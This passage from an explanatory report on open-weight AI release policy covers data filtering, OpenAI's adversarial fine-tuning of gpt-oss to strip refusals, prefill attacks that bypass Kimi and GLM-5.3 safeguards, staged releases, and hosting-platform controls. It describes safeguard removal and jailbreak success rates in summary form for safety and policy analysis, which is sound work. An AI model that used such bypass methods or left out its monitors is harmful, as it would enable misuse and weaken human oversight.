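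Filtering also has considerable practical problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it promising for open-weight models but warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. A filter has to work in every language the model learns from, and larger models that learn more from each example may need stricter filtering.

### Testing a model with its safeguards removed

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what the most capable attackers could do with it. Wallace's team first trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, with rewards for complying with harmful requests. This reduced refusals to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. The team then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on specialist biology data with a web browser, and had it solve hacking challenges. They assumed an attacker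 with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. Cybersecurity training helped very little, and without hints the model solved none of the simulated networks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

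A developer who decides this way doesn't need to know how well refusals resist prefills, because the test has already removed the refusals. It is sensible to assume they will fail. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that Moonshot AI's model complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests and up to 99.4% with one fixed prefill.

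The method can still underestimate the danger. Wallace and colleagues had little training data for some skills and gave the model only simple tools. They also did not try adding the filtered-out documents back to the training data. A release is permanent, and techniques for getting more out of a model keep improving.

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. There is no agreed standard for such tests. Most research covers fine-tuning, although compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards. Government testing has sometimes come too late to affect the decision to release a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) three weeks after Z.ai, a Chinese company,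 had released the weights.

### Delaying or withholding the weights

Tse and colleagues at Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, propose sorting models into three zones. A model in the green zone would pose an acceptable risk even with its safeguards removed, so the developer can publish it. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access, for instance to vetted researchers or to customers of a hosted version. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. They set the danger thresholds lower for open weights than for hosted models.

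Their example of a staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Security partners tested the model before Z.ai published the weights on August 28. A Concordia AI researcher, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), called it the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai acknowledges in the model's documentation that its hacking abilities had developed faster than expected, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version.

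The delay did not produce lasting safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano's team works at Anthropic, a competitor, but the result fits the other evidence on open weights. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai's protections included systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, which anyone running the model locally can leave out.

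A delay is more useful for the time it gives defenders. About five months before GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar hacking abilities, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A head start of months can prevent real damage because software companies can fix flaws before attackers get the tool that finds them. Two weeks is very short for that, and biology may have no equivalent of a software patch.

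A developer could also publish most of a model and keep some layers on its own servers. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can rebuild small hidden parts fairly easily, and that exchanging data with those servers for every token slows the model down. Encryption that would let people run a model without reading its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, which are far too small to be useful here.

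### Hosting platforms and deployers

After release, most people get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, which can remove a model, restrict downloads or check who is requesting access. Tse and colleagues regard platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control. Platforms already host thousands of model versions whose makers have deliberately disabled the safeguards. Finding the illegal or dangerous ones is hard because anyone can rename and upload a copy, and the original restrictions on use often disappear from later versions.

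Researchers are developing ways to trace a modified model back to its source using patterns in the weights or a hidden watermark. A determined person can defeat both methods, and neither affects copies already downloaded. Removing uncensored copies from popular sites would still make them harder to find for people who can't edit a model themselves. A defence against prefills would then matter more for those people, because the official release would be the easiest version to get.

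Hardware is another obstacle for now. According to Cornelißen, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, which rules out ordinary home computers. Many users who cannot run the model themselves can still use it through companies that host it, and those companies can apply the same filters and account checks as the provider of a closed model.

### The case for releasing weights

Withholding a model's weights means losing large benefits. With open weights, a hospital can use a model without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that its developer never optimised for their language. Open models also reduce dependence on a few large firms. Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have strong defensive tools too, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

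Safety research depends on open weights as well. Kwon could not have used an ordinary API to trace how a prefill changes a model's activations, and almost every defence against prefills described so far came from researchers who could retrain a model or read its internal state. Outsiders can also check a developer's safety claims much more thoroughly when they have the weights.

Supporters of open release also argue that a model should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already get. If a search engine or an older open model gives the same help, withholding the new one prevents little harm. Wallace and colleagues used this argument for gpt-oss. On most biology tests, some existing open model scored at or near the level of their fine-tuned gpt-oss, although that version was generally the strongest model tested. The researchers had not fine-tuned the rival models, so they probably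 overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The added risk also depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. But an attacker on a closed service has to get past filters and risks losing their account, so an open model can add risk even if a closed one is more capable.

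Comparing each model only with its predecessors can also let danger build up over successive releases. If developers accept any release that scores no more than 3 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous biology, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model's absolute danger as well, and expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level.
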